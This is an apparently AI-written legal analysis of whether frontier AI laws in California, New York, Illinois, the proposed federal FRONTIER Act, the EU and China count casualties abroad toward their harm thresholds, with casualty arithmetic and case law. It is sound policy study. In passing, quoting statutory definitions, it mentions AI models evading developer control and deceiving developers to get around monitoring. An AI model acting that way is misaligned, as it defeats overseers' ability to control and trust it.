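# Territorial limits in AI harm definitions: why they matter little for extinction and more for mass-casualty attacks abroad

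## How a law decides which AI harms count

Laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models deal mainly with very large harms, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A law's harm definition is the clause that sets which harms trigger its duties and how much harm is required (the threshold). The definition may also have a territorial limit, which means that only harm inside the law's own jurisdiction counts. This limit can come from the law's wording or from how courts and regulators interpret it. Its effect depends heavily on the type of harm.

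If an AI system killed every human being, a regulator who counted only one country's residents would still count that country's whole population, which would pass a threshold of 50 deaths in almost any country. But if a terrorist group killed 200 people in a foreign city with help from a model that a company exported from the regulator's country, the regulator might count none of those deaths, even though the toll is four times the threshold and the regulator could easily act against the company.

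### Frontier models and harm thresholds

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in roughly this way. Because "most capable" is too imprecise for a law, legislators often use the amount of computing that went into training a model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ mathematical operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations belongs in the strictest class of general-purpose models, as Caputo explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws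 on frontier models, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026).

The computing threshold determines which models a law covers, and the harm definition determines which of their effects count. A frontier model can give one person bad medical advice, and it might also help someone make a nerve agent. Other laws already deal with much of the everyday harm. Caputo describes frontier rules as a layer on top of existing law in areas such as housing and consumer protection, aimed at dangers that only the most advanced systems pose. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's note on SB 53, draws the same contrast between catastrophic risk and more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and privacy. A harm threshold separates frontier rules from existing law and lets a small regulator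 spend its time on a few very bad outcomes.

The casualty threshold is a political choice. An earlier draft of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The enacted law sets it at more than 50, or more than $1 billion in property damage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a similar scale for an AI catastrophe, at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which is also the scale of the top tier in China's natural disaster relief plan. These figures seem to fit a terrorist attack or a bad earthquake, and human extinction comes under such laws only because it is vastly larger than those disasters.

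### From one city to the whole world

A mass-casualty event kills or seriously injures tens to thousands of people, usually in one place, so all the victims may be outside the territory a law covers. Extinction, the death of every human being, would also kill everyone inside that territory.

Global disempowerment means a lasting loss of human control over the future in every country, with or without mass death. Bengio and colleagues define two related ideas. In a "loss of control scenario", AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In "passive loss of control", people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. Neither definition requires any deaths. Disempowerment is therefore harder to classify, because a harm definition based on deaths may not cover it at home or abroad, and that gap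 has more to do with the kind of harm than with territory.

Writers on AI risk often put all these outcomes into one class. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) has a single category of "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", defined by severe consequences that are difficult to reverse. This grouping works well enough for listing dangers, but it is too coarse for questions about territorial limits because a severe, irreversible catastrophe can happen entirely outside a country's borders.

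Models cross borders more easily than most dangerous goods. Some developers keep the model on their own computers and sell access over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights (the trained numbers that determine a model's output) anyone can download, run and modify. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from a US developer such as Meta. If the chatbot gives false health information, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but Tran considers the US developer's responsibility legally unsettled.

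### Three places where territory enters a law

A law can set territorial limits on the conduct it governs, the injuries it counts, and which authority receives reports or has power to act. People who call a law "territorial" or "extraterritorial" often mean only one of these, usually conduct.

An AI law can set which companies it binds separately from where deaths must occur to count. In an invented example, a company based in Estmark sells its frontier AI model in Norland and other countries, and attackers use the model to kill 200 people in a city in Suderland. If Norland's law binds every company that sells a model in Norland but counts only deaths in Norland, the Estmark company must obey the law, but the 200 deaths don't count. If the law instead binds only companies headquartered in Norland but counts deaths anywhere, it doesn't bind the Estmark company, though all 200 deaths would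 count if a Norland company had built the same model.

The fact that a law applies to foreign companies doesn't show whether it counts harm to foreign victims. VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*, a law firm's guide, describes the EU AI Act's scope as extraterritorial because the Act can apply to AI systems that companies develop and deploy outside the EU. That description concerns companies' conduct and doesn't settle whose injuries count. The definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of that part of the Act, are mixed on this point. The definition of "systemic risk" refers to the Union market, while the definition of a "serious incident" includes a person's death and names no place.

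American judges have applied different territorial limits to conduct and injury under the same law. The European Community, on behalf of its member states, sued the cigarette manufacturer RJR Nabisco in the United States under RICO, a federal law against racketeering, over an alleged scheme that involved money laundering. SCOTUSblog's *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. The European Community* reports a two-part holding. A RICO violation may rest on crimes committed abroad if the statutes against those crimes also apply abroad, but a private plaintiff must prove an injury inside the United States. The injury rule concerned private lawsuits, so it does not determine how a regulator should count deaths under an AI law.

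A harm definition that says nothing about place, or a silent definition, does not necessarily cover harm anywhere in the world. In *RJR Nabisco, Inc. v. European Community* (2016), the Supreme Court presumed that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Courts look for that indication whether the statute regulates conduct, affords relief or merely gives courts jurisdiction. If they find none, they look at the statute's "focus". The case is domestic if the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States, even if other conduct took place abroad. The reach of a frontier AI law could therefore depend largely on whether its focus is the developer's behaviour or the victims' injuries. However, the presumption is a rule for federal law, and SB 53 is a state law.

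An older American statute, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (in Title 15 of the US Code), applies different territorial rules to conduct, injury and authority, and its limit on injury is explicit. Its section on exports exempts most chemicals that a company makes only for sale abroad and labels accordingly. The exemption ends if the chemical presents an unreasonable risk to health "within the United States" or to the country's environment. A danger to the foreign buyer's workers or neighbours does not end the exemption, even though the producer is in the United States and subject to its law. For certain chemicals, however, the exporter must notify the US regulator, which must then notify the importing country's government.

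A law that defines harm without a territorial limit can also be narrowed by its rule on which authority receives reports. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the AI Act's rule on reporting, requires providers of "high-risk" systems (AI in certain sensitive uses, a separate category from frontier models) to report a serious incident to the authorities of the member state "where that incident occurred". Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidance, describes a fallback in which the provider uses the deployer's business location if the exact place is unknown. A death in Brazil seems to meet the definition of a serious incident, but the reporting rule does not clearly identify an authority to notify. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers report to California's own Office of Emergency Services wherever the incident happened.

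Legislatures might want a territorial limit partly because they answer to their own voters. Representative Jay Obernolte, sponsor of a federal frontier AI bill from July 2026, promised that it "will protect Americans from catastrophic risk", as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Act's opening article, in the copy at AGORA, refers to protection against "the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union". Tran traces the habit to sovereignty, since states prefer to keep regulatory authority over new technology inside their own borders, and debates on liability have mostly stayed there too. Both phrases are statements of purpose and don't settle which deaths count, but they make a territorial reading more plausible than it might look to someone who cares about all victims equally.

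### Duties before harm, duties after it, and weighing

The effect of a territorial limit also depends on the kind of duty. According to AGORA's text, SB 53 has several forward-looking duties, which require developers to assess or reduce a risk before any harm has happened. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, when it releases a new frontier model, a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. At that stage nobody knows where an attack would take place. A developer assessing whether its model could help kill more than 50 people at home will usually be studying the same ability that could help kill as many abroad, so a territorial limit may remove little from these duties.

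An incident duty is a duty to report or respond once something has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. By then the location is known, so a law with a territorial limit can exclude the event outright. The threshold of 50 does not apply to all of these duties. Under SB 53, a single death or bodily injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a frontier model. Incident duties are also of no use against extinction, because nobody would be left to report or respond.

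Tran argues that scholars and regulators have worked far more on preventing harms than on what follows them, such as compensation, and that liability rules confined to one country suit cross-border harms poorly. The argument rests largely on comparisons with fields such as nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, because AI has so far produced few cross-border cases to study. It still gives reason to expect that borders will cause the most difficulty after a harm has occurred.

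Under a weighing test, a regulator compares the size of a risk with benefits or costs instead of deciding only whether a harm crosses a threshold. The AI Act and the glossary by Bengio and colleagues both define risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity, so every additional death adds to the risk, even after a threshold would have been crossed. If a regulator in a country with one per cent of the world's people left out foreign deaths, it would count only about one per cent of the deaths from extinction. SB 53's legislative findings mention balancing benefits against material risks and care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but these are statements of intent, and the law's central definition still uses a threshold.

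### The argument

A law that counts only harm within its own territory still covers human extinction, because extinction would push the number of deaths in almost any country past a threshold such as 50. But it might not cover a mass-casualty attack abroad, because all the deaths could occur outside that territory.

The claim that territorial limits matter little for extinction is secure only for a yes-or-no threshold, and it does not obviously extend to a disempowerment in which nobody dies. The claim that they matter more for attacks abroad looks strong for incident duties but much weaker for a developer's duty to assess its model before release. The premise that harm definitions have territorial limits also needs testing, and it comes first because SB 53 sets a threshold of 50 people without specifying where they must be.

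## Which frontier AI laws count deaths abroad

The main American texts on frontier AI are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act. All four set their threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and none requires those people to be in the state, or even in the United States. That leaves courts and regulators to decide whether deaths abroad count. The European Union and China use territorial wording, but the EU's refers to its market and China's to the users of a service, so neither has a plain rule that only domestic deaths count.

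### The American texts and their status

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second and final version of New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028 to publish a safety framework and begin annual independent audits.

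Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's definitions closely follow those in the California and New York laws. None of the three specifies where deaths must occur, which may reflect one drafting choice in California that the other two legislatures copied, possibly without considering foreign victims.

Representative Obernolte promised that the FRONTIER Act (the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act) would protect Americans. He and Representative Scott Franklin proposed it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026, according to Ripon Advance. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pushing for a September markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven other or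 related AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

The Senate had no agreed text either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. The senators had not published it by September 14, so nobody outside the talks could check it for a territorial limit. By September 29 the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The Future of Privacy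 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the state laws with a draft called the Great American AI Act.

The federal bills matter to whether deaths abroad count, even though states have already passed laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Federal courts, which have their own rules for statutes that don't say where they apply, would then interpret a definition that state courts would otherwise interpret under state law.

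### What the definition requires besides 50 victims

As enacted, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* have almost the same wording.

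All the harm must arise from a single incident. Ten attacks that killed 20 people each in ten cities might fail the test if a regulator treated them as separate incidents, even if all ten cities were in California. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
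- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it
- evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many mass-casualty events wherever they happen. If a group used a model's advice to build an ordinary truck bomb and killed 200 people in Los Angeles, the attack would probably not count, because a truck bomb is not one of the listed weapons and humans carried out the killing. Testing whether location matters requires an event that would clearly count at home. A nerve agent attack that killed 200 people in Los Angeles would meet California's definition if a San Francisco company's model had given the attackers expert-level help. The test is whether the same attack would also count if it killed 200 people in Jakarta.

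The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps this structure but replaces "expert-level" assistance with assistance "that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the list. It also uses the definition in a comparison of a model's benefits and risks, which the state laws do not require.

All four texts exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and harm from a combination of software to which the developer's model did not materially contribute. They also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", so if the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 200 people overseas, those deaths would not count.

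This last exclusion is fairly weak evidence that the definition reaches foreign deaths. Lawful federal activity that kills more than 50 people is much more likely to take place overseas than at home, but the exclusion applies equally to federal activity inside the country, and a state has other reasons to keep out of federal operations. The exclusion doesn't cover foreign governments, so a developer could not rely on it if a foreign army made a nerve agent with expert-level help from its Californian model.

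The definition of "deploy" applies abroad more clearly. In the state laws, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This covers both releasing an open-weight model and selling access to a model on the company's own computers, and the third party can be anywhere. The FRONTIER Act refers to making a model available "in interstate or foreign commerce", so a sale to a foreign customer is deployment. It also lists the release of a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But these provisions concern what the developer does, and they don't settle whether any resulting deaths abroad count towards the 50.

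Some incidents are reportable without meeting the 50-person threshold. Under the state laws, a "critical safety incident" includes unauthorized access to, or theft of, a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, so one injured person is enough. One injury is also enough for loss of control, as the previous section described for California. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the incident can be reportable even without an injury, provided that the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The nerve agent attack would fall under a separate heading, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", to which the 50-person threshold applies.

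Unlike the state laws, the federal FRONTIER Act does not require an injury for theft or loss of control to be reportable. If thieves copied a developer's weights and used them to kill people in another country, the developer would have to report the theft under the federal bill whether or not foreign victims counted. Under the state laws, the duty to report could depend on whether those victims counted, unless someone was also hurt at home.

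### How federal courts would read the silence

If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, courts would apply the presumption against extraterritoriality, using the two-step test from *RJR Nabisco*. The first step requires a clear indication that the law applies abroad, and the bill's references to "foreign commerce" would probably not be clear enough. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce in the securities laws did not overcome the presumption. A clause that counted deaths "in any country" would overcome it, but the bill doesn't have one.

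The outcome would then depend on the statute's focus, and the Court's decisions support different answers. In *Morrison*, Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares on an Australian exchange sued over an alleged fraud involving the bank's Florida subsidiary. The Court held that the provision focused on purchases and sales of securities in the United States, not on the deception, so the conduct in Florida was not enough to sustain their claim.

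The Court reached the opposite result in *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018). ION made components in the United States and shipped them to customers abroad, who assembled them into systems for surveying the seabed. These competed with WesternGeco's patented system, and WesternGeco lost contracts overseas. The Court allowed WesternGeco to recover the profits it lost on those contracts because the patent provision at issue focused on domestic conduct, namely exporting components from the United States.

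*WesternGeco* looks like the closer precedent for an American AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish safety frameworks, hire auditors and report incidents, and a company based in San Francisco would do most of this in the United States. If a court decided that the bill's focus was the developer's conduct, all 200 deaths in Jakarta would count towards the threshold, and the developer would have to report the attack. If the court decided that the focus was injury to people in the United States, none of the deaths would count. The developer would still have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control, because the bill requires no injury for either.

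*RJR Nabisco* gives some support to a limit based on where the injury occurs, since the Court required private plaintiffs to show an injury inside the United States. It reasoned in part that private lawsuits over foreign injuries could cause friction with other countries. That concern is weaker here. The US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general would enforce the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An American company's report to an American official seems unlikely to offend a foreign government. Congress can also write an explicit limit when it wants one, as it did with the words "within the United States" in the Toxic Substances Control Act.

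Whether foreign deaths count affects when the government could use the bill's emergency powers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. If foreign deaths count, an impending attack on Jakarta would be enough to justify an order. If they don't, the Secretary would have to show that the model also threatened more than 50 people in the United States, and a developer could challenge that finding in court.

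### How state courts might differ

State courts have their own presumptions about a law's territorial reach, so courts in the three states could interpret nearly identical wording differently. California has the most helpful precedent for counting victims elsewhere. In *Diamond Multimedia Systems v. Superior Court* (1999), investors accused a San Jose company of manipulating its share price. The California Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that the state's securities law protected only people who had bought their shares in California. It read the presumption as applying to conduct outside the state, so a law against misconduct inside California could protect investors who traded elsewhere.

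This reasoning fits SB 53 well when the developer is in California, because the law regulates what a developer assesses, publishes and reports. The match is imperfect, since the case involved a claim for damages by investors elsewhere in the United States, while SB 53 uses injuries only to define a risk. An older decision supports the opposite conclusion. In *North Alaska Salmon Co. v. Pillsbury* (1916), the same court refused to apply California's workers' compensation law to an injury in Alaska. But that statute dealt only with compensation for injuries, whereas most duties under SB 53 apply before anyone is hurt.

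Because SB 53 is a state law, a strict territorial reading would limit it to harm within California. The law would then exclude an attack that killed 200 people in New York as well as one in Jakarta. Nothing in the California Legislature's findings suggests that legislators wanted this odd result. The findings mention "Californians" when describing the benefits of AI, but refer to "the public" and "collective safety" when describing its risks.

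It is less certain whether New York's RAISE Act counts deaths abroad. Its territorial clause limits the act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", but doesn't restrict where victims must be. A developer that sells access to its model in New York would probably meet this requirement, so the clause is unlikely to exclude any leading commercial model. The legislature arguably chose not to write a similar limit for victims, since it knew how to write one for models. But the act's definition of catastrophic risk follows California's so closely that the omission may not have been deliberate.

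New York's courts have also given weight to where a victim was. In *Goshen v. Mutual Life* (2002), a Florida resident who had bought an insurance policy in Florida sued under New York's law on deceptive business practices. The plaintiff alleged that the company had devised its misleading sales scheme in New York. The state's highest court rejected the claim because the law required the consumer to be deceived in New York. That law is part of the General Business Law, which also contains the RAISE Act.

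The Illinois Supreme Court made a similar decision in *Avery v. State Farm* (2005). It held that the state's consumer fraud law applies only when the disputed events occur primarily and substantially in Illinois, even though State Farm has its headquarters there. SB 315 has no general scope clause like New York's. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in this State" unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee, but that wording also concerns conduct.

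*Goshen* and *Avery* dealt with consumers' private claims under differently worded laws. The RAISE Act and SB 315 create no private right to sue, and their main duties concern documents that developers must produce, so a court could easily distinguish the older cases. A developer trying to avoid reporting a foreign attack would still have better precedents to cite in New York or Illinois than in California.

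Even if foreign deaths count, the state laws differ on where officials may send incident reports. Illinois lets officials send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but lists no foreign authority. New York lets its new AI office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which could include the government of the country where people died. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours, and none of them limits this to American authorities.

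### Laws that refer to a territory

The EU's AI Act has territorial wording in its central definition, that of "systemic risk". Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, have "a significant impact on the Union market", and be able to spread at scale through the value chain. That impact can come from a model's reach. It can also come from harmful effects, either actual or foreseeable, on people's health and safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't specify where those effects must occur.

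This wording can be applied to the Jakarta attack in at least two ways. A regulator could argue that a model on sale across Europe has a significant impact on the Union market once it has helped kill 200 people anywhere. The developer could reply that deaths without consequences in Europe fall outside the definition. Article 55 gives the developer some support, because it requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". But that phrase might only distinguish risks to the EU as a whole from problems in a single member state.

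The reporting rules are more favourable to counting deaths abroad. Article 73, which sends reports to the member state where an incident occurred, applies to high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty under Article 55 to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities "as appropriate". Neither this duty nor the definition of a serious incident depends on location, and a single death is enough to meet the definition. The AI Office could therefore reasonably expect a report on the Jakarta attack even if the systemic-risk definition left those deaths out.

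The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers have been able to use to show compliance since July 2025, does little to narrow this. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assess four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The descriptions of these risks contain no territorial limit. For other risks, signatories work from the Act's definition, including its reference to the Union market. The Commission's digital omnibus proposal of November 2025, which led to the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act, mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems and simplified compliance. It left the definition of systemic risk and the duties in Article 55 unchanged.

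China's rules have a clearer territorial limit, but it applies to services rather than deaths. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public within mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. The measures would therefore not cover a Chinese company that sold a model only to foreign customers, whatever those customers did with it. They also have no casualty threshold, so 200 deaths in Jakarta would not trigger any specific duty even for a company that also serves Chinese users.

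Later Chinese rules have added duties without changing this approach. Rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for stronger monitoring of AI risks and stronger safety supervision. It also widened the liability of foreign organizations and individuals who endanger China's cybersecurity. China can therefore act against more conduct abroad, but the harm in question is still harm to China.

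A territorial limit can also come from defining risk in terms of national security. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report to the US government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning models whose abilities posed a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The order's examples included making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical or biological weapons. It had no casualty threshold, so it could have covered a model that could help make a nerve agent before anyone died. Deaths from an attack abroad would have mattered mainly as evidence of a danger to the United States. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

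### The same 200 deaths under each law

Frontier AI laws differ on whether they count deaths abroad. China's measures count only domestic harm, in the sense that they protect the domestic public and have no rule for casualties elsewhere. The EU's rules are partly limited to domestic harm, because their definition of systemic risk refers to the Union market but their definition of a serious incident has no territorial limit. It is unsettled whether the federal FRONTIER Act counts foreign deaths, although the case that it does seems stronger. The argument that California's SB 53 counts only domestic harm is weak. In New York and Illinois, the case for counting foreign deaths is stronger than under the FRONTIER Act but weaker than under SB 53.

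The table applies each text to a hypothetical nerve agent attack that kills 200 people in Jakarta. In this scenario, a US developer's frontier model gave the attackers expert-level help that was not publicly available, and the developer offers the model in each jurisdiction.

| Law | Threshold | Wording on place | Likely treatment of the 200 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | None for victims | Probably count; *Diamond Multimedia* supports this |
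| New York RAISE Act (in effect from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; none for victims | Probably count, but with less support from the state's case law |
| Illinois SB 315 (in effect from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | Disclosure duty covers activity "in this State"; none for victims | Probably count, but with less support from the state's case law |
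| Federal FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Same as California | "Interstate or foreign commerce" for deployment; none for victims | Unsettled; count if the bill's focus is the developer's conduct |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (in force) | No number; significant impact on the Union market | "Union market"; risks "at Union level" | Uncertain; count only through an effect on the Union market |
| EU AI Act, serious incidents involving models with systemic risk (in force) | One death | None for victims; report to the AI Office | Probably reportable |
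| China's 2023 generative AI measures (in force) | No casualty threshold | Services to the public within mainland China | No specific duty |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | No casualty threshold; serious risk to security or to national health, safety or economic security | "National" health, safety and economic security | Relevant mainly as evidence of a danger to the United States |

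## When a national casualty count crosses the threshold

If a court decided that one of the American laws counts only casualties inside its own jurisdiction, the nerve agent attack on Jakarta would no longer qualify. A pandemic that killed a few thousand people worldwide still might, and extinction certainly would.

### The formula

Let *D* be the total number of people an event kills or seriously injures. The American laws treat deaths and serious injuries alike, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries make 55 casualties. If a share *s* of the casualties falls inside the jurisdiction, the national count is *s* × *D*. With a threshold of *T*, a law with a territorial limit applies when:

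*s* × *D* > *T*

Dividing both sides by *s* gives the total that the event must exceed:

*D* > *T* / *s*

With a threshold of 50, an event that has half its casualties at home must harm more than 100 people in total to cross it. If only one casualty in a hundred is at home, the total must exceed 5,000, and if none are, no total is large enough. Without a territorial limit, the total only has to exceed 50. A territorial limit therefore works like a higher threshold, but the increase depends on *s*, the share of an event's casualties that are at home.

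The formula covers only the casualty count, so the examples below assume that each event also meets the other conditions in the American definitions, such as arising from a single incident.

The formula also assumes that the law counts people by where they are harmed. The US count would exclude an American tourist who died in Jakarta and include an Indonesian tourist who died in Los Angeles. A legislature could instead count its own citizens wherever they are, but the Jakarta attack would then reach the threshold only if more than 50 victims were American.

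### Evenly spread harm, extinction and a single city

The simplest assumption is that harm falls on every country in proportion to its population, so the share *s* is the country's share of the world's people. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a world population of 8.2 billion and a US population of about 342.6 million, or 4.2%. An evenly spread harm would therefore need to cause about 1,200 casualties worldwide (50 ÷ 0.042) before more than 50 of them were in the United States.

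The EU has 452 million people, according to Eurostat figures reported in *Where is the EU's population growing the most?* (Thomas, 2026), and would reach a threshold of 50 casualties at a worldwide total of about 900. This is only an illustration, because the AI Act has no casualty threshold. California had 39,529,000 people in July 2025, according to the California Department of Finance's *E-6. Population Estimates and Components of Change by County* (2026), and would reach the threshold at about 10,400. Malta, which has the smallest population in the EU at 588,000, would reach it at about 700,000. These totals assume that casualties are spread worldwide in proportion to population.

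In an extinction, a country's casualty count is its whole population. The US count would be almost seven million times the threshold, and even Malta's would be more than 11,000 times the threshold, so the size of the country hardly matters.

An attack that kills people only in Jakarta leaves the national count at zero in all four jurisdictions, whether it kills 200 people or 20,000.

The table applies a threshold of 50 to all four. Its last column gives the chance that a single attack would happen outside the jurisdiction if everyone in the world were equally likely to be at the target.

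| Jurisdiction | Share of world population | Total needed if harm is evenly spread | Count in an extinction | Count for 200 deaths in Jakarta | Chance that a random attack falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2% | About 1,200 | 342.6 million | 0 | 96% |
| European Union | 5.5% | About 900 | 452 million | 0 | 94% |
| California | 0.48% | About 10,400 | 39.5 million | 0 | 99.5% |
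| Malta | 0.007% | About 700,000 | 588,000 | 0 | 99.99% |

### How likely an attack is to fall outside the count

The chance that a random attack falls outside a jurisdiction is 1 − *s*, where *s* is again the population share. For the United States, that is about 96%. If ten attacks took place at independently chosen random locations, the chance that none was in the United States would be about 65%. For California, it would be about 95%.

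These figures are only a baseline because attackers don't choose targets at random. Their choices depend on whom they want to hurt, where they can travel and what materials they can get, and real attacks have not been spread in proportion to population. The location of the developer's customers may also matter, because if a company sells its model mainly at home, more of the people who might misuse it will live there, though they could still attack abroad. The true chance for the United States could be well above or below 96%. The baseline is mainly useful as a reason not to assume that most attacks involving an American model would happen in America.

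### Why the spread of harm matters as well as its size

Concentrating harm in one place can make a national count more or less likely to cross the threshold, depending on the total. If an event's 200 casualties are spread evenly across the world, about eight are in the United States, well short of the threshold of 50. If all 200 are in one randomly chosen place, there is about a 4% chance that the place is in the United States and the event counts.

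With 5,000 casualties, the comparison reverses. If they are spread evenly, about 209 are in the United States, well above the threshold. If they are all in one random place, the chance that the event counts is still only about 4%. The average US count is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether the law would apply.

An evenly spread pandemic with 5,000 casualties would therefore cross the threshold in the United States, but not in Malta, where the expected count is less than one, or in California, where it is about 24. If courts read SB 53 as counting only harm within the state, the law could exclude a pandemic that a federal law with the same threshold would cover.

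Real pandemics do not spread this evenly, especially at first. By March 13, 2020, COVID-19 had killed 4,955 people, according to the World Health Organization's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020). China had 3,180 of those deaths, or 64%, but only about a sixth of the world's people. The other 1,775 deaths were spread across 122 countries and territories with confirmed cases, an average of about 15 each. At that stage, a typical country's death count would have been below 50, even though the worldwide total was almost a hundred times that.

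A pandemic may cross the threshold sooner than a count of deaths alone would indicate. SB 53 also counts serious injuries but does not define them (text at AGORA). If severe illness qualifies, a country could pass 50 casualties well before its fiftieth death.

A territorial limit can also delay when a growing harm counts. Suppose a pandemic's casualties are spread evenly across the world's population and double every week. The US count would pass 50 about four and a half weeks after the worldwide total did. The delay would be nearly eight weeks in California and nearly fourteen in Malta. A lower threshold would be crossed sooner both domestically and worldwide, but the delay would stay the same because the number of doublings depends only on the jurisdiction's share of the casualties. The delay matters most for incident duties. A developer might have no duty to report the pandemic as a catastrophic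 harm until the domestic count crossed the threshold, when the worldwide total would be many times larger.

If every country counts only the casualties on its own territory, an attack can exceed the threshold worldwide without exceeding it in any one country. For example, an attack in a border town might kill 40 people on each side. The total would be 80, but neither country's count would exceed the threshold of 50. In an extreme and very unlikely case, an event could kill exactly 50 people in each of 200 countries, for a total of 10,000 deaths, and still not exceed the threshold in any of them.

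Even a very large total does not guarantee that a particular country's casualty count will cross the threshold. About 7.9 billion people live outside the United States, so a catastrophe could in principle cause up to that many casualties without any in the United States. Extinction would cross the threshold because it would kill everyone. Whether any smaller catastrophe counts depends at least partly on where the victims are.

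### Separating the threshold from the territorial limit

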